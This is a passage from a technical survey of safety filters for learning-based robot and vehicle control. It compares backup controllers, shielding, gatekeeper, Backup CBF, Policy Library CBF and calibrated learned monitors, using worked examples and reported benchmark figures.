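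These percentages don't show how much longer the task policy stayed active because of the proofs. Measuring that would require the same runs with the proofs switched off, and neither paper reports results for them. Each successful proof marks a cycle in which the filter would otherwise have called the backup, and 2,945 such cycles make up about a fifth of the run. That suggests a large effect, but only roughly, because the car would have taken a different path after the first of those takeovers, and with this backup it might have stopped. The benchmark also counts interventions without measuring their effect on lap time or return.

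The method takes a lot of computing time. On a desktop computer, computing the initial verified region took about 20 minutes, each new proof took less than a second, and a check without a proof took about 10 milliseconds. Repair was much slower, with ten simulated laps taking 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend repairing the backup in a simulator before deployment.

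### Learning the disturbance

A finer proof still assumes the same range of disturbances. If that range is too pessimistic, the filter can learn a better one from data, usually with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, which is small near past measurements and larger where data are scarce.

Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues applied this idea in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014). Their filter uses a Gaussian process to estimate the range of plausible disturbances at each state, then computes the largest set in which some controller can keep the system despite the worst of them. The set grows if the data show that disturbances are weaker than assumed and shrinks if they are stronger. For the vehicle in the fog, evidence that the forward push never exceeds 0.5 m/s², rather than 1 m/s², would raise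 the permitted speed from 9.6 to 10.2 m/s.

The 2014 work included tests on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues developed the method further in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Their quadrotor learned a flight controller by trial and error without crashing. When the researchers introduced a strong disturbance, the quadrotor retreated from it safely. During flight, the filter compared its model with new measurements and became more cautious when the two didn't match.

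The underlying calculation, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, requires exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) therefore avoids computing the largest safe set. Engineers supply a simple linear backup controller and a region that the system provably never leaves under that controller. A Gaussian process then learns how actions change the state, while the task policy learns through reinforcement learning, using trial and error to increase its reward.

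The shield applies the usual simplex test, predicting one step under the task policy and then up to N steps under the backup. But it also computes an ellipsoid for each predicted state that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. All the ellipsoids must satisfy the safety constraints, and the last one must lie inside the backup's region.

Wide ellipsoids make the shield cautious. They can be wide because data are scarce or because the engineer demands high confidence. Risk adds up over time, so a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 per step allows a total risk of up to 2% over 200 steps. To keep the same total over 2,000 steps, the engineer would have to lower the risk per step to 1 in 100,000, which widens every ellipsoid.

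### Horizon, computation and caution

Goodall describes the horizon N as a trade-off between computation and conservatism. With a small N, the backup has little time to return to its region, so the shield refuses states from which a slightly longer recovery would succeed. With a large N, every check takes longer. On the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole, choosing one action with a model built from 1,000 data points took these times:

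| Horizon | Time per action |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.75 s |
| 20 steps | 1.65 s |
| 40 steps | 2.79 s |
| 100 steps | 6.50 s |

A real pole needs correcting many times a second, so even the shortest of these checks would be too slow without faster software or hardware. The alternative, simulating many random futures, is even slower when the required level of safety is high. It took 116 seconds with 5,000 samples and 100 steps. Showing with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per step would take about 46,000 samples.

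Lengthening the horizon eventually stops helping, as it did for the vehicle at 3.2 seconds. Goodall reports that there is usually a point beyond which more steps have no significant effect on the shield. In one navigation task, 20 steps were enough for a moving point to brake from its top speed, while three others with weaker acceleration needed 40. An engineer can therefore set N to cover the backup's longest recovery and use any remaining computing time elsewhere.

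Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, its measured safety probability was 1 on all ten. On seven tasks, its average return was the highest, or tied for the highest, among methods that also reached 1. On the hardest-looking navigation task, which has two obstacles, it earned 15.5, against 11.3 for the dynamic model predictive shielding of Banerjee and colleagues. The standard errors were 6.1 and 8.0, so the difference could be due to chance. It did worse on a cart-pole task that rewards moving the cart, with 30.7 against 65.1.

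These results can't isolate the effect of the safe-set estimate. The other two shields were given the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances or sensor noise, while Goodall's shield had to learn the dynamics and ran with both disturbances and noise. The methods also trained the task policy differently, which affects return no matter what the shield allows.

The tenth task, Hopper, shows most clearly how a small safe set can severely limit a system. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables that earns 1 point per step for staying upright and a bonus for moving forward. The verified region around its balanced position was tiny compared with the states it passes through while hopping. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned task policy never controlled the robot. The robot still stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned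 1,000 points, so the results table lists it as perfectly safe and tied for the best return among the safe methods.

Goodall attributes the problem to the backup and its verified region, and suggests richer or learned backups that can stabilise the robot over a wider range. A longer horizon would have been the wrong fix here. Even a larger certified set would help only as far as the task policy can use it under the takeover test, which the next section covers.

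### When the larger set is wrong

A filter can also recover performance by accepting unsafe states. Suppose the vehicle in the fog learns from dry roads that its backup controller can brake at 8 m/s². It therefore drives at 14.3 m/s and covers a kilometre in 70 seconds. On a wet road, it can brake at only 4 m/s². Stopping now takes almost 33 m, so the vehicle hits an obstacle 20 m ahead at about 10 m/s. Until an obstacle appears, the performance records show the vehicle taking 23 seconds less per kilometre than it would with the correct estimate.

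Uncertainty estimates protect only partly against this error. A Gaussian process is less certain in states the car has not visited, but a car on a wet road can have the same position and speed as it had on a dry one. Unless the model also receives information about the road surface, its uncertainty estimate stays low because it has old data for that position and speed.

Goodall's guarantee depends on a well-calibrated model, one whose stated uncertainty covers its actual errors. Early in training the model was not yet well calibrated, and safety violations occurred. The proof also assumes that the predicted states approximately follow a bell-shaped distribution. In Goodall's checks on the first navigation task, 13 of 21 prediction steps failed a test of that assumption. With 5,000 samples per step, the test detects even slight departures, and Goodall considers the approximation good enough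 in most tasks. But the shield relies on the extreme tail of the distribution, where a small error in shape can multiply a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Formal proofs have the same weakness, because they establish safety only for the model. Maderbacher and colleagues' racing car can change speed instantly, which the designers chose to keep the verification simple. Such a car has no braking distance, so the verified region would be far too large for a real car, however carefully the tool checked it.

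The filter should therefore keep comparing its predictions with what happens, and return to a smaller set if errors exceed the stated range more often than the model allows. Before deployment, engineers should also test the backup from states at the edge of the enlarged set, since states well inside it would have been safe under the old estimate too. Learned classifiers, which label states safe or unsafe directly from data, make the same kind of error (see the section on learned monitors).

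A repair needs new evidence only if it changes the filter's assumptions about the vehicle or the road. Cutting a verification tool's time steps from half a second to a tenth, or extending the horizon from two seconds to three, takes more computing time but leaves those assumptions unchanged, so the added states are safe if the original model was sound. Removing the 5 m margin or assuming stronger brakes does change the assumptions, and only measurements of the sensor, the brakes and the road can justify that.

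## Takeover tests that fire too early

A filter can interrupt a task policy that would have stayed safe, even if the filter's estimate of the recoverable set is exact. This happens because the filter checks whether the backup would succeed if it started now, not whether the task policy's own path is safe. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup".

Suppose the vehicle approaches a railway crossing at 10 m/s. No train is due for 20 seconds, and the task policy would drive straight across. The crossing is 8 m long, counting the vehicle's length. The backup brakes at 4 m/s², so the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop (ignoring the 10 m buffer). The vehicle can safely drive over the tracks but can't safely stop on them, because a train will come eventually.

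When the vehicle is 12 m from the tracks, the task policy would clear the crossing in two more seconds, but the backup would stop the vehicle half a metre onto the tracks. The state is therefore in the largest safe set but outside this backup's recoverable set. A filter that keeps the vehicle inside the recoverable set will never let it cross, because the backup's stopping point moves forward gradually as the vehicle drives and has to pass over all 8 m of track before it reaches the far side.

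### Backup CBF: keeping the backup available

Backup CBF changes the task policy's action just enough to keep the backup usable. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, set out the method step by step. The filter simulates the backup for T seconds from the current state x and computes

h(x) = min{ smallest safety margin along the path, margin inside the safe resting set at time T }

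The backup can recover exactly when h is at least zero. At each control cycle, the filter applies the usual barrier condition to every margin along the simulated path.

As long as h is not negative, at least one action always meets these conditions, namely the backup's own. If the vehicle follows the backup, the predicted path stays where it was, so the margins along it don't shrink.

At the crossing, the smallest margin is the distance between the stopping point and the tracks, d − v²/8, where d is the vehicle's distance to the tracks. With α(h) = h, as in the earlier barrier example, the vehicle can hold 10 m/s only while this margin is at least 10 m. The filter therefore starts slowing the vehicle 22.5 m before the tracks, and the vehicle then creeps towards the crossing without ever entering it.

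Chen and colleagues found that a good backup policy often gives a recoverable set close to the largest safe set. The two sets aren't close at the crossing, and increasing T doesn't help because braking stops the vehicle on the tracks however long the simulation runs.

### Model predictive shielding: one step, then the backup

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a filter that simply switches between the task policy and a backup controller. At each step, the filter simulates one step of the task policy followed by up to N steps of the backup. If the simulated path stays safe and reaches a region where the backup can hold the system indefinitely, the filter applies the task policy's action unchanged. Otherwise, the backup acts for that step.

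This test suits robots that meet unfamiliar surroundings, because it checks only the current state and doesn't need a proof covering every possible arrangement of obstacles. Bastani notes that a designer can set a time limit and treat an unfinished check as a failed one. This is safe, but a slow computer then causes takeovers unrelated to danger.

In one 0.1-second step, the vehicle travels 1 m under the task policy, and it then travels another 12.5 m while braking. Shielding therefore doesn't take over until the vehicle is less than 13.5 m from the tracks, which is 9 m closer than with Backup CBF. But shielding also keeps the vehicle in front of the crossing, where control switches rapidly between the task policy and the backup.

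### gatekeeper: searching for a later switch

The filter could instead check whether the backup would succeed if it started later. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) introduced such a filter in *gatekeeper* and flew a quadrotor with it among obstacles that the aircraft sensed in flight.

gatekeeper starts from the path that the task policy would follow over the next few seconds, a period called the search horizon. For each possible switching time within it, the filter builds a candidate path that follows the task policy up to that time and the backup afterwards. A candidate is valid if it stays safe throughout and ends in the backup's safe resting set. The filter commits to the valid candidate with the latest switch. At the next update it searches again, and if it finds no valid candidate, the system continues along the path it last committed to, including the switch to the backup at the end.

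At 13 m from the tracks, a switch after 0.1 seconds would stop the vehicle half a metre onto the crossing. A switch after 0.9 seconds would stop it half a metre beyond the far side, so gatekeeper lets it drive on. The outcome depends on the search horizon:

| Filter | First intervenes | Does the vehicle cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 22.5 m before the tracks | No |
| Model predictive shielding | 13.5 m before the tracks | No |
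| gatekeeper, 0.5 s search horizon | 13.5 m before the tracks | No |
| gatekeeper, 1 s search horizon | Never | Yes |

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, worked out how much this method can lose compared with computing the best safe path from scratch. They measure the loss as a cost L for each moment, which is zero when the system follows the task policy's path exactly and positive otherwise. If the search covers the period from t to t + H and the switch comes at time s, the extra cost is at most

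∫ L dτ, taken from s to t + H

Before the switch, the candidate follows the task policy's path, so its loss is zero. The best safe path can't have a negative loss, so the candidate's total loss is an upper limit on how much worse it is than the best safe path.

Suppose L is 1 whenever the system departs from the task policy's path, and the filter searches 6 seconds ahead. If the latest valid switch is at 4 seconds, gatekeeper departs from the path for at most 2 seconds more than the best safe path would. The filter can compute this bound while running, so an engineer can log it and see where the backup causes the most deviation. The bound is loose when even the best safe path needs a detour. It also covers only deviation within the search horizon, so it doesn't limit the return lost over a whole episode.

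Switching as late as possible doesn't always lose the least performance. A vehicle that drives to the end of a blocked road before turning back may lose more than one that turns off early. The 2025 version can therefore choose the switching time that minimises L. If the backup path from each switching point is also the best possible one, the result is as good as full path optimisation.

Agrawal and Panagou tested this on three simulated aircraft flying in formation through 24 zones where weapons could reach them. The aircraft could not fly slower than 80% of their top speed, so the backup could not stop them. Instead, it steered each follower onto the leader's path, which a planner had already found to be safe. Only gatekeeper kept every aircraft out of the zones. It needed 3.61 seconds of computing for all three flights, compared with 9.49 seconds for an ordinary barrier filter and 302.65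 seconds for repeated path optimisation.

The barrier filter also slowed the leader, whose path was safe, because the aircraft approached the edge of a zone faster than the barrier condition allowed. gatekeeper deviated from the desired paths about as much as the optimiser did, but this doesn't prove that gatekeeper was close to the best safe flight, because the optimiser planned only a short way ahead and entered some of the zones.

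### Which filter accepts more states

If shielding accepts a state, gatekeeper does too, as long as gatekeeper's search horizon is at least one step. Shielding accepts a state if the backup works after one step of the task policy. Gatekeeper also tries switching after one step, and it may find a later switching time that works when the one-step test fails. Kim and colleagues therefore describe shielding as a special case of gatekeeper.

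The relation to Backup CBF is weaker. If Backup CBF does not change the task policy's action at a state or at any recoverable state close to it, gatekeeper accepts that state too. The system then follows the task policy exactly for a short time, and Backup CBF guarantees that it stays recoverable, so the backup would still succeed at the end of that time.

This argument fails on the edge of Backup CBF's filter-inactive set, where Backup CBF may leave the action unchanged and then immediately start correcting it, so there may be no stretch of uncorrected motion to rely on. Kim and colleagues therefore claim the result only for the interior of the set. The proof also allows the stretch to be as short as necessary, but in practice gatekeeper tests switching times at fixed intervals and could miss a very short stretch.

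Both results compare the filters one state at a time, with the same task policy, backup and model. They don't show that gatekeeper always gets a higher return, because the filters later lead the system to different states.

### The Michigan comparison

Kim and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared backup CBF, shielding and gatekeeper in simulation. In the first test, a point mass had to get around a circular obstacle, which the task policy passed on one side and the backup policy on the other. Backup CBF and shielding rejected many states because the backup's path to the other side was blocked, even though the task policy could have continued from those states and switched to the backup later. The gatekeeper filter accepted a visibly larger region of states.

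The second test used a narrow hallway with a pocket to one side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The task policy drove straight to the goal, and the backup retreated to the pocket. The goal area also counted as a safe place to stay. Partway down the hallway, the robot may be unable to return to the pocket in time but still able to reach the goal. The vehicle at the crossing faces the same difficulty.

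The third test used a detailed car model on a five-lane highway. The car's own lane was clear. The backup moved the car to an empty lane further over, but a moving obstacle occupied the lane in between. The table gives averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

| Test | Filter | Steps under the task policy | Reached the goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
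| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

With gatekeeper, the hallway robot waited in the pocket only for the first pass instead of retreating every time, and it left for the goal once a later switch was valid. On the highway, the first two filters made the car change lanes unnecessarily.

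All three filters ran fast enough for the time available, which was 100 ms per update for the hallway robot and 50 ms for the car, so computing time isn't a reason to choose one over another here. gatekeeper tries the latest switching time first and stops when it finds a valid one. On the highway the first attempt always succeeded, so the search was short, but in the hallway it often had to check many earlier times. Checking them all in parallel cut the average computing time there from 10.86 to 1.30 ms without changing the robot's behaviour.

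The hallway result is stronger because two filters failed the task, whereas all three finished on the highway. The comparison doesn't report how much the extra lane changes added to travel time or reduced comfort. Measuring the share of steps with an intervention also makes Backup CBF look worse than a switching filter, because a tiny correction counts the same as a full takeover. Each test had only five trials, and the scenarios suit a search over switching times. Panagou, who helped develop gatekeeper, also co-wrote the comparison. The results show that the one-step test can stop a robot from finishing its task, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use.

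### What a longer search depends on

Searching further ahead requires a model that is accurate for longer. In the hallway test, gatekeeper predicted up to 10 seconds ahead under the task policy and 12 more under the backup. If its estimate of the obstacle's speed had been off by 5%, the obstacle's predicted position would have been off by 3.3 m after 22 seconds. Shielding predicted 12.1 seconds ahead in the same test, so the same speed error would have put the position off by 1.8 m.

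Repeating the search corrects such errors only while the system can still change course. Once the vehicle is too close to the tracks to stop before them, it has to drive on, and the backup cannot help if the motor cuts out. Under the one-step test, the vehicle never has to rely on its motor to escape. A task policy that reacts to new camera images may also choose actions the filter did not predict, so a controller has to keep the vehicle on the committed path whatever the task policy later proposes.

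A search that is too short brings back the original problem. The one-second search was enough at 10 m/s, but suppose the vehicle has stopped at the edge of the crossing and can accelerate at 2 m/s². It would have to accelerate for about 2.3 seconds before the backup could stop it on the far side. With a one-second search, gatekeeper would hold it there indefinitely, as shielding would. Switching times that are too widely spaced can have the same effect.

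No search makes up for a poor backup, because every valid candidate must still end with the backup succeeding. If traffic blocked the car's backup lane for gatekeeper's entire lookahead period, gatekeeper would eventually interrupt the car even if its current lane were clear. In an extreme case, Bastani experimented with a cart balancing a pole and removed the part of the backup that brings a moving cart to rest. The shield kept the pole up, but the cart could barely travel because it had to stay close to a standstill. The causes of a small recoverable set, covered in the previous section, therefore limit all three filters.

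### Adding the task policy to the safe manoeuvres

A more direct remedy is to let the task policy's own path count as evidence of safety. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) does this with a filter that adds the task policy to a library of manoeuvres, such as stopping, swerving left and swerving right.

At each control cycle, the filter simulates every policy in the library for a fixed time and discards those whose paths break a safety limit. Each remaining policy gives a barrier condition that determines a set of permitted actions. The filter chooses the policy with the largest set and applies the action in that set closest to the task policy's action. If no policy qualifies, the filter uses the one with the largest safety margin, with no guarantee of safety.

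On the highway with a blocked backup lane, the task policy's path down the clear lane would pass this check by itself. But if the filter chooses another manoeuvre whose permitted set excludes the task policy's action, it may still correct a policy whose path is safe.

The four main simulations were each run 100 times. In the first, a delivery robot drove through hospital corridors with 50 moving people. It also met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved faster than it could, so it could escape only into a side room. In the second, there were obstacles on a patch of black ice. The other two simulated quadrotor flight, one through a warehouse and one among 48 moving spheres. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision or with no permitted action left.

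| Test | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper | Backup CBF | Policy Library CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridors | 90% | 86% | 98% | 12% |
| Icy highway | 73–80% | 76–82% | 34–62% | 0% |
| Warehouse flight | 77% | 68% | 74% | 0% |
| Flight among spheres | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Computing time per step | 0.2–2.8 ms | 1.4–18.0 ms | 5.0–97.4 ms | 2.5–23.4 ms |

The icy highway results are ranges because the single-backup filters were given different backups (braking or changing lanes). In the warehouse, the library contained 64 flight directions, stopping, and the task policy. With only four directions, 8% of runs failed.

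These figures mostly measure what happens when the backup stops working. Kim and colleagues checked each backup under the initial conditions and then changed the conditions during the run, which invalidated the assumptions behind the guarantees of gatekeeper and the other two filters. The library also contained manoeuvres that the single-backup filters lacked, such as entering a room. A separate highway test is a better measure of performance. Across six fixed obstacle layouts, the library filter passed at a target speed of 10 m/s, the highest tested. Backup CBF reached 5 m/s with its better backups, gatekeeper 2.75 m/s and shielding 2.5 m/s.

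The experiments vary the number of manoeuvres and the rule for choosing among them, but the task policy is always in the library, so they don't isolate the benefit of including it. When Kim and colleagues kept the library but chose whichever manoeuvre needed the smallest immediate correction, the hospital robot reached its goal in 1% of runs instead of 86%. They suggest that this rule kept the robot on its route until it had too little time to avoid the stretchers. Interfering as little as possible at each step can therefore worsen the result over the whole run.

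The library filter also gives a weaker guarantee than the other three. Its manoeuvres don't have to end in a safe resting state, so a successful check covers only the simulated period. Suppose the vehicle from the barrier example is travelling at 20 m/s, 22 m from the barrier, and the filter simulates one second. Holding speed and full braking both pass the check, because neither covers 22 m in a second. But full braking needs 25 m to stop, so a crash is already unavoidable. The barrier condition would start slowing the vehicle earlier and might keep it out of that state, but isn't guaranteed to.

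Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only when every policy in the library is a certified backup with valid barrier conditions and the surroundings don't change. Adding an uncertified task policy can prevent unnecessary takeovers, but safety is then no longer proven beyond the simulated period.

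## Learned monitors that refuse safe actions

The takeover tests in the previous section simulate a known model of the machine and its surroundings. Engineers rarely have such a model for a robot that works from camera images, so they train a monitor on recorded examples. Tuning the monitor to miss fewer dangers also makes it interrupt a harmless task policy more often.

### From a risk score to a takeover

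A learned monitor computes a risk score from the current observation and the proposed action. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor refuses the action and the backup controller takes over. To train the monitor, engineers record many actions and label each one hazardous if the backup fails to recover afterwards, and safe otherwise.

Suppose the vehicle approaching the barrier has a camera instead of a distance sensor, and engineers test its monitor on 200 hazards and 800 safe actions:

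| Threshold | Hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 (15%) | 16 (2%) |
| 0.4 | 10 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| 0.2 | 4 (2%) | 200 (25%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 catches six more hazards and refuses 120 more safe actions. This happens because some safe scenes score higher than some hazards. A shadow across the road can look like an obstacle, for example. If every hazard scored above every safe action, a threshold between the two groups would avoid both kinds of error. (Some filters score safety instead of risk, and for those a higher threshold is the more cautious one.)

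### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration gives engineers a guarantee about missed hazards that they wouldn't get by choosing the threshold through trial and error. They score n hazards with the monitor, none of them used in training. For an allowed miss rate δ, they compute δ(n + 1), round it down to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest of the n scores as the threshold.

If a new hazard comes from the same source as the n held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score falls below the threshold, which puts it in one of the lowest k places. The chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

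Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters this way, with 598 held-out hazards and an allowed miss rate of 2%. This makes δ(n + 1) equal to 11.98, so the threshold is the 11th lowest score. A 2% miss rate requires at least 49 hazards and a 0.2% rate at least 499, and it would be hard to stage that many near-crashes on a real machine.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a threshold from one unlucky set can miss more than 2% of hazardous proposals. It applies to each hazardous proposal, not to a whole drive. It holds only if the hazards met in use resemble the held-out ones, so it fails if engineers calibrate on random driving and then install a task policy that heads straight for gaps.

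Conformal calibration doesn't limit refusals. A monitor that assigns scores at random would still meet the 2% bound, but only by refusing about 98% of all actions, including safe ones. A calibrated filter refuses fewer safe actions when its scores better separate safe actions from unsafe ones, which depends partly on what information the monitor receives.

### When safe and unsafe cases look alike

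Many recent monitors use a world model, a neural network that predicts how a robot's observations will change in response to its actions. An encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent, which the world model uses to make its predictions. A latent filter receives only the latent and the proposed action.

Suppose the barrier can block either the left or the right lane, and the encoder keeps the vehicle's speed and lane but omits the barrier. The filter then receives the same input for driving on in the left lane whether that lane is blocked or clear, so it can refuse the dangerous action only by also refusing the safe one. Changing the threshold or improving the classifier cannot fix this. World models are trained to predict the next latent accurately, and an encoder can do well at that while omitting details that matter for safety.

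Mootz and colleagues turned this into a measurement. Two recorded observations almost never produce exactly the same latent, so they group similar latents with similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. In this toy case, an engineer has sorted 100 safe actions and 20 hazards into four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
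| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 15 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards and 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all three cells to catch every hazard, so it refuses at least 60% of the safe actions.

The general proof uses the same count. Let cell j hold a_j safe actions and b_j hazards. A filter that accepts no hazards must refuse every cell where b_j is at least 1, so the number of safe actions it refuses is at least the sum of a_j over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

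A single hazard can cause many refusals. If the engineer tolerates one miss in 20, the filter can accept cell B, and refusals fall from 60% to 30%. An encoder that keeps one more detail might split B into a cell with 28 safe actions and no hazard, and another with two safe actions and the hazard. The overlap then falls to 32%, and the filter misses no hazards.

The overlap also depends on cell size. With very small cells, each recorded action has a cell to itself, and the overlap is zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but not for predicting how many safe actions a finished filter will refuse.

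### The maze experiment

Mootz and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block stands in one of seven places. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and speed, so a latent filter can react to it only if the encoder preserves that information. Each action is a series of five pushes, and the backup controller brakes the ball. If the ball hits the block or a wall, either while being pushed or while braking afterwards, the action counts as a hazard. Of the random actions in the recorded data, 16.8% were hazards.

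The comparison covered three latents. The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from a world model that was also trained to predict safety labels. The safety latent comes from a small separate encoder trained on safety labels alone. Each latent got the same kind of classifier, calibrated to a 2% miss rate.

| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
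|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

At about the same miss rate, the filter with the separate encoder refused roughly half as many safe actions as the other two. The refusal rates are far below the overlaps because a trained classifier can tell cases apart within a cell and calibration allows some misses. The refusal rates also don't follow the order of the overlaps exactly. The jointly trained latent had slightly less overlap than the planner latent, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

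The filter on the planner latent met the 2% target over all hazards but accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block, as the last column shows. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. The filter on the planner latent treated both scenes the same in every pair, refusing the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent classified both scenes correctly in 10% of pairs, and the one on the safety latent did so in 86%. Engineers should therefore count misses separately for each kind of hazard, and can use paired scenes to check whether the encoder preserves information about a particular object.

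The cost of caution also depends on the encoder. This table gives the share of safe actions refused at different allowed miss rates:

| Allowed miss rate | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% | 37.7% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% | 16.3% |
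| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

If the designer tolerates a 20% miss rate, the choice of encoder hardly matters. It matters most for strict filters. (The section on safety margins uses these figures to work out the price of one avoided hazard.)

In the full-state column, included as a reference, the classifier received the exact positions of the ball and the block. It was missing no information, but the filter still refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than the filter that used the safety latent. The small classifier evidently used its input poorly. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that the encoder dropped information, and an engineer should try a better classifier before training a new encoder.

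Mootz and colleagues then let the planner run with each filter. "Stopped" means the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions. The first three columns cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and the contact rates cover all 150.

| Filter | Backup used | Stopped | Goal reached | Wall contact | Block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
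| Full state | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filters on the first two latents cut the success rate roughly in half, mostly by stopping the ball. With the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, while contacts fell from 48% to 7% of episodes. The full-state filter intervened in half the episodes without lowering the success rate. Its 74% is only two or three episodes more than the safety-latent filter's 72%. The two filters were therefore about equally good at letting the planner finish, and both mostly replaced collisions with stops.

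The comparison isn't quite even. With the safety latent, the ball had more contacts (7%) than with the planner latent (4%) or the jointly trained one (1%), so some of the extra goals may have come from accepting more risk. However, a ball that stops early also has fewer chances to hit a wall. In this run, the filter on the safety latent also used a different classifier, trained together with its encoder, which refuses 19.4% of safe actions instead of 16.1%. The hazards used for calibration came from random actions, so the 2% bound doesn't cover the planner's proposals.

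The study covers one simulated maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues trained each of the first two latents only once. The gap between 39% and 72% is too large to be due to chance over 109 episodes, but another training run could have produced a planner latent that kept information about the block. They also tried only one weight for the safety labels they added to a world model, and a larger weight might work better.

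### How earlier systems chose their thresholds

Conformal thresholds are fairly new in this field. Two influential 2020 methods for safe reinforcement learning used learned risk scores but set their thresholds in other ways.

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation, and handed control to a learned recovery policy whenever the estimate exceeded a threshold. The estimate discounts later violations, so a violation that is certain to happen in k steps scores γᵏ, where γ is the critic's discount factor. They tuned the discount factor and the threshold for each task, with final thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35.

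These thresholds are hard to compare across tasks because the timing of a takeover also depends on γ. In one navigation task, the threshold was 0.3 and γ was 0.8, so a certain violation would trigger a takeover up to five steps ahead (0.8⁵ is 0.33). In a maze task, the threshold was 0.15 and γ was 0.5, which gives only two steps of warning despite the lower threshold. Raising γ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when γ was too high, the predicted risk spread so far from the obstacles that the critic barely distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

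The Recovery RL researchers tuned every method to maximise the number of successes divided by the number of violations, after adding one to each. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation. When the task was to pull one block out from among others, it succeeded with fairly few violations over a range of thresholds, while the rival methods were more sensitive to the size of their safety penalty. But this ratio can hide large differences. A system with 99 successes and 9 violations scores the same as one with 199 successes and 19 violations.

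Recovery RL was also tested on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Over three runs per method, it was generally safer and more successful than either an unconstrained learner or one that adds a safety penalty to its objective, and its success-to-violation ratio was about three times that of the next best method. All of its violations occurred while the task policy was in control, so the monitor had missed them. A lower threshold might have helped, but the monitor would then have refused more actions. In the simulated block task, more than 95% of violations occurred after the recovery policy had taken over, so it either took over too late or was too weak to prevent them.

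Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained the critic to overestimate risk on purpose. Their method has no backup policy. If an action scores too high, the system draws another from the task policy, up to 100 times, and if none passes it takes the least risky one it has drawn. The threshold follows the recent failure rate:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − failure rate in the last round of training)

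With γ = 0.99, an allowed rate of 5% and a recent rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.0003. If the recent rate rises to 8%, the threshold becomes negative, and the monitor rejects every action with a risk estimate of zero or more. The system then always takes the least risky action it has sampled, even if that action makes no progress.

In simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks, this method cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues lowered the allowed failure rate, failures fell in every task, but reward improved more slowly. Even with a limit of zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training because the critic was still inaccurate. They warn that too much overestimation would leave the system without any acceptable action, so they capped the number of draws at 100.

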